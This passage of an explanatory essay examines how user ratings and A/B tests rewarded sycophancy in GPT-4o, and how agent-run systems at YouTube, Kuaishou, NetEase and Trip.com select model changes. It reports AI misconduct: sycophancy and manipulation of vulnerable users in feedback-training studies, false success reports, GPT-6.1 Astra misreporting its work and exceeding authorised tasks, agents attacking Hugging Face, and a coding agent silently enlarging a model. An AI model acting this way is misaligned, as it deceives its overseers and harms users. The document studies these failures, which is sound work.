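User approval affected the update twice, first in training. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to give answers that score well. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

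User approval counted in training and again in the launch decision, because the A/B test relied on ratings, preferences and usage. Suppose a change in training makes answers less useful, which lowers the share of thumbs-up ratings by one percentage point, and also more flattering, which raises it by three. Training on ratings reinforces the change because of the net gain of two points. The A/B test then shows the same gain, which counts as a success. Adding users to the test would only measure the gain more precisely.

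A second check is most useful when it catches errors the first one misses. If two checks each miss 20% of faults, only 4% get past both when the misses are independent, but 20% do when both miss the same faults, and the second check then adds nothing. LinkedIn had a milder version of this problem when it graded a ranking model with the same grader it had trained the model to imitate.

Flattery tends to raise ratings, so using ratings in the launch decision would have favoured flattering models even if OpenAI had kept the ratings out of training. Choosing models by reading time reduced local news in the earlier example in the same way. Training on ratings makes the problem worse because it can make every candidate more flattering before the test begins.

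OpenAI had also used people's preferences in training before April 2025. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli's notes on a Wall Street Journal report, quotes people involved in the training as saying that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of answers. ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day. Early versions that relied heavily on this data improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked the model, so engineers kept using such signals in later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

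### Why the A/B test did not reveal the fault

None of the measures that decided the launch tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI already knew about the problem. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance. But that work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

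The ratings were also short-term. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer on reading it, so it is only a surrogate for whether the answer helped. If ChatGPT tells a user to send an angry resignation letter, the user might give the answer a thumbs-up that evening and regret sending the letter later. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

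Return visits served Microsoft well as a measure at Bing, where satisfied people came back to search again, but people can also return to a chatbot because they have become dependent on it. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may turn to ChatGPT more often, but in either case a company can't assume that a rise in daily use means that people are better off.

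Serious harm also affected a small minority of users. In late 2025 OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test group of 100,000 people would include about 70 of them. If all 70 stopped giving thumbs-up ratings, the average approval rate would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points. Random variation between two groups of that size could easily produce a difference of 0.2 points. People whose delusions the model encourages may well also rate it highly.

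The same test could have detected the harm if OpenAI had counted it directly. A rise from 70 such users in one group to 140 in the other would be nearly five standard errors, provided the company could recognise them reliably. At the time, it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

The champion, a version from late March called GG, had a similar fault. An A/B test can't reveal a fault that both versions share, because it measures only the difference between them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI still went back to GG after withdrawing HH, because an even older model would have restored the older personality but lost gains in maths, science and coding.

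### How much a tester's unease is worth

OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to its testers. But vague unease is weak evidence. A team that dislikes change might feel it about every update, and nobody outside the company knows how often testers feel it about models that turn out to be fine. People remember the warning about HH because it proved correct.

The reliability of testers' warnings depends heavily on their false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound updates that make them uneasy. In a hypothetical set of 100 updates, ten have a serious fault that the metrics miss, and testers feel uneasy about eight of those ten. If they also feel uneasy about 30% of the 90 sound updates, they raise 27 false alarms, and only 23% of their warnings are right. If they feel uneasy about 5% of the sound updates, 64% of their warnings are right.

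OpenAI could not have worked out its testers' true false-alarm rate from its launches, because it had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. Even if testers had raised no false alarms about four sound updates, the true rate could still have been as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level. Testers also try candidates that are never released, so the company could learn faster by asking them to record a verdict on each one before they see any A/B results.

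A warning can justify a delay even if it is probably wrong. In the example with 27 false alarms and eight correct ones, holding back every update that worries the testers is worthwhile if a bad launch does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as delaying a good one. Releasing a sycophantic model to 500 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI gave at the time, could plausibly do far more harm than that. The company could also have responded to the testers' unease by grading a sample of answers from the A/B test for flattery and basing its decision on the scores.

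### Experiments on training with user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the first use of approval, in training. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained it towards answers with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones.

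The conversations covered four kinds of use. In the first, people told the chatbot, as they might tell a therapist, that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In the second, they asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they could not see the error. In the third, they wanted advice about a risky choice, and in the fourth, they asked about politics. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use and violence, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with extreme political opinions.

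In those first experiments, all the simulated users gave feedback that the model could exploit. The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

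An A/B test based on average approval could promote such a model. If the share of positive ratings rises by 30 percentage points among the vulnerable 2% of users and stays the same among everyone else, average approval rises by 0.6 points. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model also scored no worse than the original on standard offline tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

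Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Scores on standard tests improved, but the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations barely declined, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from claiming false successes. But the assistant learned instead to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

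Harmful behaviour also increased sharply in other models, including one more than three times as large. The study had no real users. It shows what training can do if some people reward harmful answers, but the researchers chose how many did so and what they rewarded.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for cases in which it might lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values. The most common severe problem, distortion of beliefs, was a risk in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems received a thumbs-up more often than average.

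A company that trains models on such ratings, or compares models by them, would therefore reward the risky conversations. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer and supplies rewards during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. The user ratings are observational and come only from people who chose to give them. Sharma and colleagues add that some people may want to defer to a chatbot.

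### Experiments on the answers people prefer

Other experiments concern selection, because they hold the models fixed and ask people to judge them, much as users do in an A/B test. The largest is reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 leading models. On average, the models endorsed a user's actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time.

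They then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
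| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

People nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They were also 13% more willing to return to the chatbot with similar questions in the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give a percentage. In the live conversations, the difference in perceived quality was more than four standard errors from zero with only 800 participants. A company that ran this experiment as an A/B test and judged it by ratings would have confidently promoted the sycophantic version.

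Making the replies less warm and human, or telling people that the replies came from an AI, did not significantly weaken the effect on their judgement. A company therefore can't fix the problem just by toning down the flattering language. The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral version, so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism. They also measured people's intention to return after one conversation, while OpenAI measured whether people came back.

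In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The other 45% preferred the neutral or the challenging chatbot, so a company that promotes a single winner for everyone gives them a chatbot that they would not have chosen.

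Chatbot usage can be misleading in a similar way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages. They also went on longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. This may be partly because people who were going to talk for hours anyway are more likely to reach such subjects. But whatever the cause, a test that counts messages would give the chatbot a higher score for these longer conversations.

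Users who recognise flattery may not make choices that discourage it. In the focus groups described in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, participants who could identify overt flattery still felt drawn to it.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality. It committed to blocking them because of indirect measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and might first release some updates to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.

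The promise does not specify how strong a qualitative signal has to be or who can insist that it be acted on. Bank supervisors expect reviewers to have enough independence and standing to get a model changed. The Model Behavior team was expert enough to notice the fault in HH but could not stop the launch.

By August 2025 OpenAI was measuring sycophancy on live traffic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the main version of GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, with the latest GPT-4o. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5 scored 0.052, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, OpenAI graded a random sample of real answers and found sycophancy 69% less common in GPT-5's answers to free users and 75% less common in its answers to paying users. The offline evaluation had therefore predicted the size of the live improvement fairly well.

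OpenAI calls the live figures preliminary and gives only relative changes, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, and the card does not make clear whether a separate grader produced the live figures. If the same grader produced both the training scores and the live figures, the live figures may overstate the improvement, as LinkedIn's grades could.

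Outside reviewers from Stanford psychiatry and the organisation Common Sense Media also judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Grading a random sample of single answers could miss the same patterns. In October 2025 OpenAI released another update, for which it had consulted more than 170 mental health experts. It reported that the update reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

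Some users found the safer model cold, and the pressure to raise usage continued. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman also wanted "better use of user signals". OpenAI had begun measuring sycophancy, but teams still had to increase daily use, as HH had done.

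OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it every day, a share that Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. Some had become deeply attached to it and felt that the newer model did not understand them in the same way. Their loyalty would count in favour of GPT-4o on any measure of return visits.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

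In September 2026 OpenAI called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out long tasks with little human help, because of the results of its own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that these tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks that people had authorised without checking with them first.

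NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had improved on "model laziness", including a tendency to give up when a task became hard. But Jain said it had not met the company's standard for staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done. Under a launch rule, the challenger would have failed two guardrails despite improving on one metric.

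OpenAI had a much easier case for stopping Astra than for stopping HH, because Astra's testers had measured specific faults and had a standard to compare them with, while HH's testers had only an impression. The decision on Astra therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep its promise to block a popular model because experts feel uneasy about it. In published comments, Jain also weighed the faults against the model's greater persistence rather than against a favourable A/B test.

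The circumstances had changed too. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that summer, that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from releasing models without outside safety checks. A bad launch would have been unusually damaging. But OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to go ahead, because Anthropic released a new model the same day and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin.

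OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning, which uses reward signals, for later versions of GPT-6. If the rewards resemble the tests that Astra failed, the model could learn to pass those tests without behaving better elsewhere. Safety data had a similar effect on Williams and colleagues' chatbots, which scored better on benchmarks but kept exploiting vulnerable users. To check for this, OpenAI would need tests that it had kept out of the retraining.

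## When software agents propose, test and select the challengers

In the cases so far, people designed the challengers and chose which to test. In 2026, several companies described systems that give much of this work to software agents, language models that can write code, run it and act on the results over many steps. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system YouTube uses to improve the models that rank its videos.

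### From idea to live test at YouTube

An engineer starts the process by giving a research idea to the offline agent, which runs on Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent works in one of three roles, changing either the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the ranking model during training), the structure of the neural network, or the reward (the quantity the ranking model learns to maximise).

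Each proposal is a short explanation and a change of about ten lines to the existing code. The agent's prompt includes a journal of past experiments with their offline scores and any live results. It also specifies a set mix of cautious and adventurous proposals. Without that instruction, the agent tended to suggest a setting of 0.1 and then one of 0.11. The system trains a model for each proposal, which usually takes hours, and scores it on stored data.

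Once a day a second agent, the online agent, ranks the candidates in the journal by how well it predicts they will do on YouTube's main live metrics. It trains the candidates that are new to the top group, assigns live users to them and records the results in the journal. If a candidate already in a live test drops out of the top group, the agent ends its test. Engineers review the metrics at the end.

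The guardrails are instructions in the online agent's prompt, such as to keep a certain metric from rising by more than 1%. The agent is supposed to take them into account when it ranks candidates, but Wang and colleagues describe no statistical test with a known error rate for checking whether a candidate meets them.

Daily ranking can also end a test too soon. An agent that re-ranked its candidates every day would probably have dropped YouTube's earlier change to how it treated tabloid-style videos, which lowered watch time at first and raised it later. Wang and colleagues do not say how long their live tests ran. In one search, though, their system found better values for four reward settings in two weeks using only live results, so none of those tests can have lasted more than two weeks.

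The agents run about 100 experiments a week, whereas engineers working by hand ran one to ten. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Using the language model cost about $20,000 over six months, excluding the cost of the computers that trained the ranking models.

### Gains on one page and gains across the site

The results cover two parts of YouTube, which the company calls surfaces. For each change, Wang and colleagues report the effect on two unnamed metrics, one for the surface and one for the whole of YouTube. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

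| Change | Effect on YouTube as a whole | Effect on the surface |
|---|---|---|
| **First surface** | | |
| New optimiser | +0.06% [+0.03, +0.09] | +0.12% [+0.05, +0.19] |
| Training four times as fast | −0.01% [−0.05, +0.03] | +0.06% [−0.02, +0.13] |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% [−0.03, +0.05] | +0.09% [+0.04, +0.15] |
| New network structure | +0.06% [+0.02, +0.11] | +0.14% [+0.08, +0.21] |
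| Refinement of that structure | −0.02% [−0.05, +0.01] | +0.12% [+0.05, +0.19] |
| New reward | +0.05% [+0.02, +0.08] | +0.17% [+0.13, +0.22] |
| New settings for the reward | +0.05% [+0.01, +0.08] | +0.21% [+0.13, +0.29] |
| **Second surface** | | |
| New optimiser | +0.03% [+0.01, +0.05] | +0.16% [+0.06, +0.26] |
| New network structure | +0.08% [+0.04, +0.13] | +1.10% [+0.98, +1.22] |

Eight of the nine changes significantly improved their surface, but only six significantly improved YouTube as a whole. The clearest exception is the refined network structure, which raised the surface metric by 0.12% while the estimate for the whole site was slightly negative. Viewers may have moved to that surface from elsewhere on YouTube. The second speed-up also improved only its surface, but a neutral result would have justified it because it was meant to save training time.

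Effects this small are hard to distinguish from luck when a system tests many candidates. The standard error of the site-wide metric is about 0.02 percentage points. If 100 useless candidates were each tested live with that precision, the best would, on average, appear to gain about 0.05%, roughly as much as most of the significant site-wide gains in the table. Wang and colleagues do not say how many of the 100 weekly experiments reach live users, so the size of the winner's curse is unknown. They report that the agents' changes did better on average than most of the launches engineers had made by hand in the previous six months, beating 64% of them on the site-wide metric and 73% on the surface metric. The engineers' gains were inflated too, but probably by less, because the engineers had fewer candidates to choose from.

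A test at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, raises the same question about where a gain came from. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adjusts the rules for ranking goods sold through short videos. It looks up similar past experiments, proposes a rule, tries it on 10% of traffic and revises it. The fifth version raised the value of goods sold by 4.8% (interval 2.4% to 7.3%). Sales across the whole platform rose by only 0.19% (interval −0.38% to +0.76%), so some of the extra sales may have displaced sales elsewhere in the app.

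Platform sales were one of four guardrail metrics. Jiang and colleagues report gains on all four, but every interval includes zero. The test does show that large losses are unlikely. For example, the intervals exclude a fall of more than about 0.4% in platform sales or 0.1% in watch time.

Human experts reached a gain of 2.7% after ten rounds over 14 days, while the agent needed five rounds over eight days. The agent's lead of 2.15 points is only about 1.1 standard errors, so the comparison does not show that its rule was better. Each of the agent's versions was also tested for only a day or two, which is too short to tell a lasting gain from a novelty effect.

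### An agent that rewrites the reward

YouTube's system works on two levels. Let Φ stand for everything the agents can change, θ for the numbers inside the ranking model, L for the error that training minimises, and M for the live metric. Then

θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimises L(θ, Φ)

Φ* = the Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ)), within limits such as training cost

Ordinary training solves the first problem. The agents work on the second, which engineers used to do by trial and error.

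A new optimiser or network structure helps the ranking model to predict the same quantity more accurately. A new reward changes the quantity itself, and so changes what the model is trained to pursue. In the table's "new reward", the agent multiplied the old formula by an extra factor:

old reward = (A + B) × C

new reward = F × (A + B) × C

F = max(floor, 1 − x/scale)

YouTube does not disclose the components, but F indicates whether the user is actively engaging with the site. Suppose x were the number of minutes since the user last touched the screen. Half an hour of music playing while someone cooks would then earn less reward than half an hour of a video they keep pausing and replaying. The ranking model would learn to recommend less background music, although nobody had decided this. The A/B test would reveal the change only if it affected one of the metrics.

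The agent can't choose between rewards by comparing training errors, because some rewards are easier to predict. A model that predicts only clicks will have a smaller error than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, regardless of which is better for users. So the agent uses other offline measures, such as how closely a model's predictions match which videos people watch for a long time.

It looks for new ingredients by searching the logs for patterns, such as people spending longer on videos that get shared. This is only a correlation, so a reward for sharing could also favour videos that people pass on without watching, which would be causal Goodhart.

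A new reward also affects later candidates, which train on it until someone replaces it, so it biases them all in the same direction. People at OpenAI decided to add users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, whereas at YouTube the launch metric can shape the training goal without such a decision, because the agent keeps the rewards that score well on that metric.

### From 374 ideas to ten launches

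*AgentX* (Lao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader system, also at Kuaishou. One agent proposes ideas, another writes the code and a third runs and judges the live tests. Three copies of the system ran for three weeks on the main video feed and on a section for local services. They produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review, 100 reached a live test and ten qualified for launch. Eight of the ten were changes to the main feed, and together they raised time in the app by 0.561%. The other two, in local services, brought in more than 100 million yuan a year in revenue.

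The review before the live tests rejected few ideas for being bad. Of the 268 that failed the review, 65% needed a setting that another experiment was already using, and only about three failed because the hypothesis was weak or a guardrail was at risk. It was therefore mainly the live tests that separated good ideas from bad ones. If Kuaishou uses the usual 5% significance level, 100 useless candidates would produce two or three wins by chance, so up to a quarter of the ten successes could be false. The total of 0.561% has no confidence interval and is inflated because it adds up winning results.

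Lao and colleagues also compare a worker with an engineer who works by hand:

| Per week | AgentX worker | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments running at once | 12 | 1.5 |
| Changes that qualify for launch | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Gain in app time | 0.0623% | 0.0167% |
| Share of ideas that qualify (not weekly) | 2.7% | 5.1% |

A worker produced almost 14 times as many launchable changes as an engineer but only 3.7 times as much extra app time. On average, each of its changes therefore added about a quarter as much app time as an engineer's, or a third excluding the two local-service changes, which aimed at revenue. To gain the same app time from workers, Kuaishou has to launch three or four times as many changes, and a guardrail that applies to one launch at a time allows each of them to lower a metric by the permitted amount.

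AgentX also researches model designs, and here again offline success only weakly predicted live success. In a separate study, it combined techniques from recent papers and completed 180 training runs. On public data, 104 of the resulting models beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's production model. Of the 22 that entered live tests, five improved the live metrics and two qualified for launch.

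### How strictly the systems apply guardrails

A fourth system, AutoLR, has the strictest rule. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *AutoLR*, describe how the games company NetEase uses it to improve recommendations in DASHEN, its app for gaming communities. Engineers fix an offline score that combines measures related to clicks and watch time, along with a list of protected metrics. A candidate is feasible only if

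q × (new value − current value) ≥ −ε, for every protected metric

Here q is +1 if a higher value is better and −1 if a lower value is better, and ε is the largest loss allowed on that metric. If ε is 0.001 for one metric and the candidate worsens it by 0.002, AutoLR rejects the candidate no matter how much it improves the score. The rule compares measured values without allowing for noise, so a candidate whose true loss is exactly ε would pass about half the time, as it would under Airbnb's impact guardrail.

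In AutoLR, ordinary software rather than a language model applies the rule for keeping candidates. If a feasible candidate raises the score by more than a set threshold, AutoLR keeps it and builds later candidates on top of it. If the gain is somewhat smaller, AutoLR "packs" the candidate, storing it without changing the baseline, and it discards the rest. Engineers then decide which promising candidates to test on live users, and a Launch Review meeting decides which of those to release to everyone.

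AgentX is more lenient. After a live test, it decides whether to keep the change, extend the test or discard the change. To be kept, a change must produce a statistically significant gain above a minimum size without doing unacceptable damage to the guardrail metrics. But AgentX judges that damage partly by a composite score that weights several business goals, so a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. A severe loss still blocks the change, while a moderate one sends it to human reviewers, who can make an exception if the gain is large enough.

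Lao and colleagues used a composite metric so that noise in a single metric would not block good changes, because a harmless challenger often fails at least one of many guardrails. But a composite can keep rising while one of its parts falls. For example, if watch time has a weight of one and comments have a weight of two, a change that raises watch time by 0.5% and lowers comments by 0.2% adds 0.1 points to the composite. After ten such changes, each counted as an improvement, comments are down by about 2%.

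AgentX also gives each part of the business its own guardrails, plus a few that all parts share. A team working on the main feed is accountable mainly for the feed's metrics, and may miss a loss in live streaming that the shared guardrails don't cover. Microsoft tries to avoid this by computing the same core metrics in every experiment on a product.

A/B Agent also lets gains make up for losses. It compares the versions it has tried using

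utility = weighted gains − λ × weighted guardrail losses

where λ sets how heavily guardrail losses count. The agent first scales down changes that it has little confidence in. Before a live test, people check each proposed rule and can stop it if it might damage the system. They do not edit the rule or judge whether it is likely to bring a benefit. This division of work uses engineers' knowledge of what could break, but not their doubts about what a rise in sales might mean. Dividing the reported gain in sales by the gain in orders, for example, suggests that the winning rule raised the average order by about 3.7%. That could be because it showed people better products or merely more expensive ones. An expert could ask to see how many buyers returned their purchases, which Jiang and colleagues do not report.

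### When a lucky result becomes the baseline

AutoLR needs only one training run to make a candidate the new baseline, which creates a problem that Zhang and colleagues at NetEase call the KEEP ratchet. If the candidate passed by luck, its code stays and later candidates build on it. The recorded score rises each time AutoLR keeps a candidate, so the history looks like steady progress even if some gains would vanish in a second run.

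Nobody knows how many of AutoLR's gains were false, because NetEase did not keep suitable repeat runs to measure the noise. Suppose that the scores from retraining the same candidate had a standard deviation of 0.0005. The threshold that Zhang and colleagues use to analyse the records, 0.001, would then be two standard deviations. About 2.3% of useless candidates would exceed it by chance. AutoLR completed 1,586 evaluations and kept about 70 candidates. If nearly all the candidates had been useless, about 36 would have passed by chance, roughly half the number kept.

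The software can raise its threshold to allow for noise, but the configuration that Zhang and colleagues examined had this option switched off. They recommend setting a candidate aside until repeat runs confirm it, and only then making it the baseline. This adds a modest number of runs, because only the few candidates that pass the first run need another.

Human review limits the damage from the ratchet. A false gain can waste months of experiments, but it can't reach every user unless it also passes a live test and Launch Review. Nine of these reviews recorded improvements, and in eight of them people spent between 1.0% and 1.7% more time on content. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results and don't say how many candidates failed live tests. NetEase also kept no reliable link between the offline records and the live tests, so nobody can check whether the candidates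 with the best offline scores also did best in the live tests.

AgentX applies a champion-challenger test to its own instructions. A language model reads records of past work, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites one agent's instructions. The system then runs both versions on the same tasks, and a language model scores the results. The new version replaces the old one if it scores higher by more than a set amount and passes a safety check. After five rounds, the score of the agent that proposes ideas had risen from 75% to 98%.

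That score measures how well the proposals meet a list of requirements, such as stating the evidence for an idea, but not whether the ideas help users. A lucky or misjudged win here also has wider effects than one in AutoLR, because the new instructions influence every idea the agent proposes afterwards.

### Code that wins for the wrong reason

A candidate's gain can also be real and repeatable but unrelated to the idea behind it. Wu and Hsieh (2026), in *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, used agents to improve the model that ranks places to stay on the travel site Trip.com. Three language models voted on which idea to try next and whether to keep each change, and a scientist settled disagreements. The score was the average of six AUCs on a week of held-out data. Human scientists had already raised it by 0.00118 with a redesign. The agents added another 0.00083 in about a week, using roughly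 ten times as much computing time. Each figure comes from a single run.

Some of the agents' code raised the score but was wrong. In one kind of fault, an agent made the model larger without reporting it. Larger models often predict better, so the scientists could have credited the gain to an idea that contributed nothing. The company would also have paid more to run the model.

An A/B test might not expose this fault, because users would get any benefit from the larger model. The faulty version at Bing raised revenue by making search results worse, and a better metric would have rejected it. With the larger model, the metric could be sound and the improvement real, and reviewers could find out what caused it only by comparing the code with the stated change.

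Wu and Hsieh conclude that people have to audit the code. To help them, the agents write notes on each version explaining how they carried out the idea. But an agent's notes on its own work may leave out the change that matters, so reviewers also need to read the code or have separate software report the size and speed of every model.

Automatic checks already catch some faults like this. AgentX's coding agent used to invent plausible names for data fields, so its code looked reasonable but could read the wrong information. It now has to look up each name before using it.

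When AgentX researches model designs, it also has to state in advance what the training logs should show if an idea works as intended. One design added a gate, a part of the network that controls how much of a signal gets through. The AUC rose by 0.0003, but the logs showed that the gate had stayed almost shut throughout training, so AgentX did not record the gain as a success. After it corrected one line of code, the AUC rose by 0.0022 and the logs showed the gate working. An engineer could have done the same check by hand, but probably wouldn't do it for hundreds of experiments.

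### What the agents leave to people

Software that applies a fixed rule, as AutoLR does, has an advantage over a busy team because it will not make an exception for a popular project. At Airbnb, people let about four in five flagged experiments go ahead. YouTube's guardrails are less dependable than a fixed rule because they rely on a language model, which may not follow the same instruction the same way every time.

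Agents also make good use of records. When Wang and colleagues removed the journal of past experiments from the prompt, the proposals for new optimisers scored much worse offline. AgentX records the cause of each failure and checks new ideas against these records, so it is less likely to repeat an old mistake than a team of engineers whose members change.

But the record covers only the metrics that people chose to track. If a launch raises watch time and harms something that nobody measures, the journal lists it as a success, and the agents will propose more changes like it. Testing more candidates per decision increases the metric gain from each promotion, and shifts an unmeasured property further in proportion. In all these systems, people choose the metrics that decide success, and testing more candidates doesn't add to them.

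One of AgentX's examples shows both the strength and the limit of automatic review. The agents tried ranking videos higher if people tended to share, save or replay them. In the first live test, watch time rose by 0.021%, but the number of active devices fell by 0.023%, people aged 18 to 30 used the app slightly less, and several measures of variety declined. The agent judging the test reported these side effects and concluded that the signal was too noisy. The next version counted the signal only above a minimum level and adjusted its weight to how active each user was. Watch time rose by 0.071%. Lao and colleagues state that the guardrails were stable, but they do not give the new figures for active devices, younger users or variety, so it is unclear whether the redesign removed the side effects or only produced a larger gain.

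The number of experiments also limits how closely people can review them. At half an hour each, reviewing YouTube's 100 experiments a week would take 50 hours, more than one engineer's working week. The engineers therefore review only the finalists, which the agents have already selected based on their metrics. A reviewer who sees only winners is unlikely to notice a fault they all share. Also reviewing a random sample of rejected candidates would help by showing which features had become more common among the winners.

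A slow audit can take longer than the model stays in use. Upstart's monitor took so long to analyse one lending model that the company replaced it before the analysis was finished. By its third week, AgentX was producing five launchable changes a week. Auditing every version is impossible at that speed, but a company could audit the current champion at fixed intervals and compare it with a version from several months earlier.

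Almost everything known about these systems comes from the companies that built them, which chose what results to publish and had a reason to present their systems as successes. The strongest evidence is for short-run gains on the companies' own metrics and for the speed of the work. Wang and colleagues give confidence intervals for YouTube's results, but do not report how long the gains lasted, the changes' combined effect, or how the changes affected video creators. Jiang and colleagues do not report whether shoppers came back. Trip.com released the agents' changes together with many others, so it has no live result for the agents' changes alone.

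Kuaishou could probably fill one of these gaps. Some of AgentX's ideas failed review because a holdout experiment was already using the setting they needed, so the company does run holdouts. If it kept some users off the ten changes for six months, it could measure their combined effect on time in the app and compare it with the 0.561% it got by adding up the separate tests. It could also check the same group for changes in the variety of videos people watch, or in anything else the agents weren't told to protect.
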